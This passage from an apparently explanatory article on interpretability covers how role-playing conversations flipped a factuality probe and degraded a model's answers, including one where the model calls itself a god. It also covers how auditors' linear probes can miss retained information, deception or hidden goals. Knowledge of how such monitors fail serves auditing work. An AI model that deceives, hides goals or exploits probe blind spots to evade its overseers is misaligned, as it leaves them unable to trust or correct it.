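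They then added written conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The retrained probe still separated the answers to general science questions, but it got the answers to questions about the conversation's topic backwards.

The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0% after the chakra conversation, and its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after the other conversation. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation.

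Further tests suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the probe's scores shifted each time it switched sides. Two science fiction stories, one about a language model becoming conscious and the other about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

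In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it had its usual effect before and after the conversation. The steering direction came from a different token than the factuality direction, so these results don't show that the model uses the factuality direction. The study also covered few conversations.

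These results don't point to a nonlinear code, because the direction still separated the two kinds of answer after the conversations, but with the sign reversed. As in Othello, a different label might fix this. A probe for "the answer that fits the model's current role" might work throughout, though Lampinen and colleagues didn't test one. A nonlinear probe trained on the same data wouldn't necessarily help, because that data contained no such conversations.

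### What a failed probe tells an auditor

If a linear probe fails to find a property, an auditor can conclude only that this probe, trained on these examples and labels, didn't recover it from this layer. The model may still have the information and use it.

Suppose an auditor has to confirm that one of the 64-channel GRUs doesn't retain customers' access codes after reading them. Each code is a sequence of up to nine tokens. A linear probe trained on the final hidden state recovers 1% of the codes, and an MLP probe recovers 4%. The auditor might certify that the network has discarded the codes, even though it can repeat 97% of them in full.

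A better test would be to replace the whole hidden state with one from a run on a different code, which works however the network stores the codes. The output would change to the other code, showing that the hidden state carries it. If such swaps never changed the output, they would be much better evidence that the code is absent than a failed probe. That evidence would still cover only the inputs and outputs the auditor tried. In a transformer, the auditor would also have to check the other tokens, since later layers can read those too.

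A probe can also fail because its training data were too narrow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers four reasons why probes that seem almost perfect at detecting deception can be fragile. The model might encode deception linearly but in a way that other signals easily mask, or it might use several dimensions. The probe might have learned something that merely accompanies deception, or its training examples might have been too similar. Probes retrained on text in a wider range of styles ranked a deceptive example above an honest one about 98% of the time, even in styles they hadn't seen. A failure before that retraining would have reflected the narrow examples more than how the model represents deception.

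A null result should reassure an auditor more if the probe usually detects the property when it is present. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe gives a false alarm on 5% of models without one. If the probe detects 90% of hidden goals, a null result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it detects only 30%, the chance falls only to about 16%.

An auditor can estimate the detection rate by training models to have the property and testing the probe on them. But the estimate applies to the audited model only if that model encodes the property in a similar way. In the access code example, a linear probe tested on the 1,024-channel GRUs would have recovered 99% of the sequences, and the auditor would have had no reason to expect it to fail on the smaller network.
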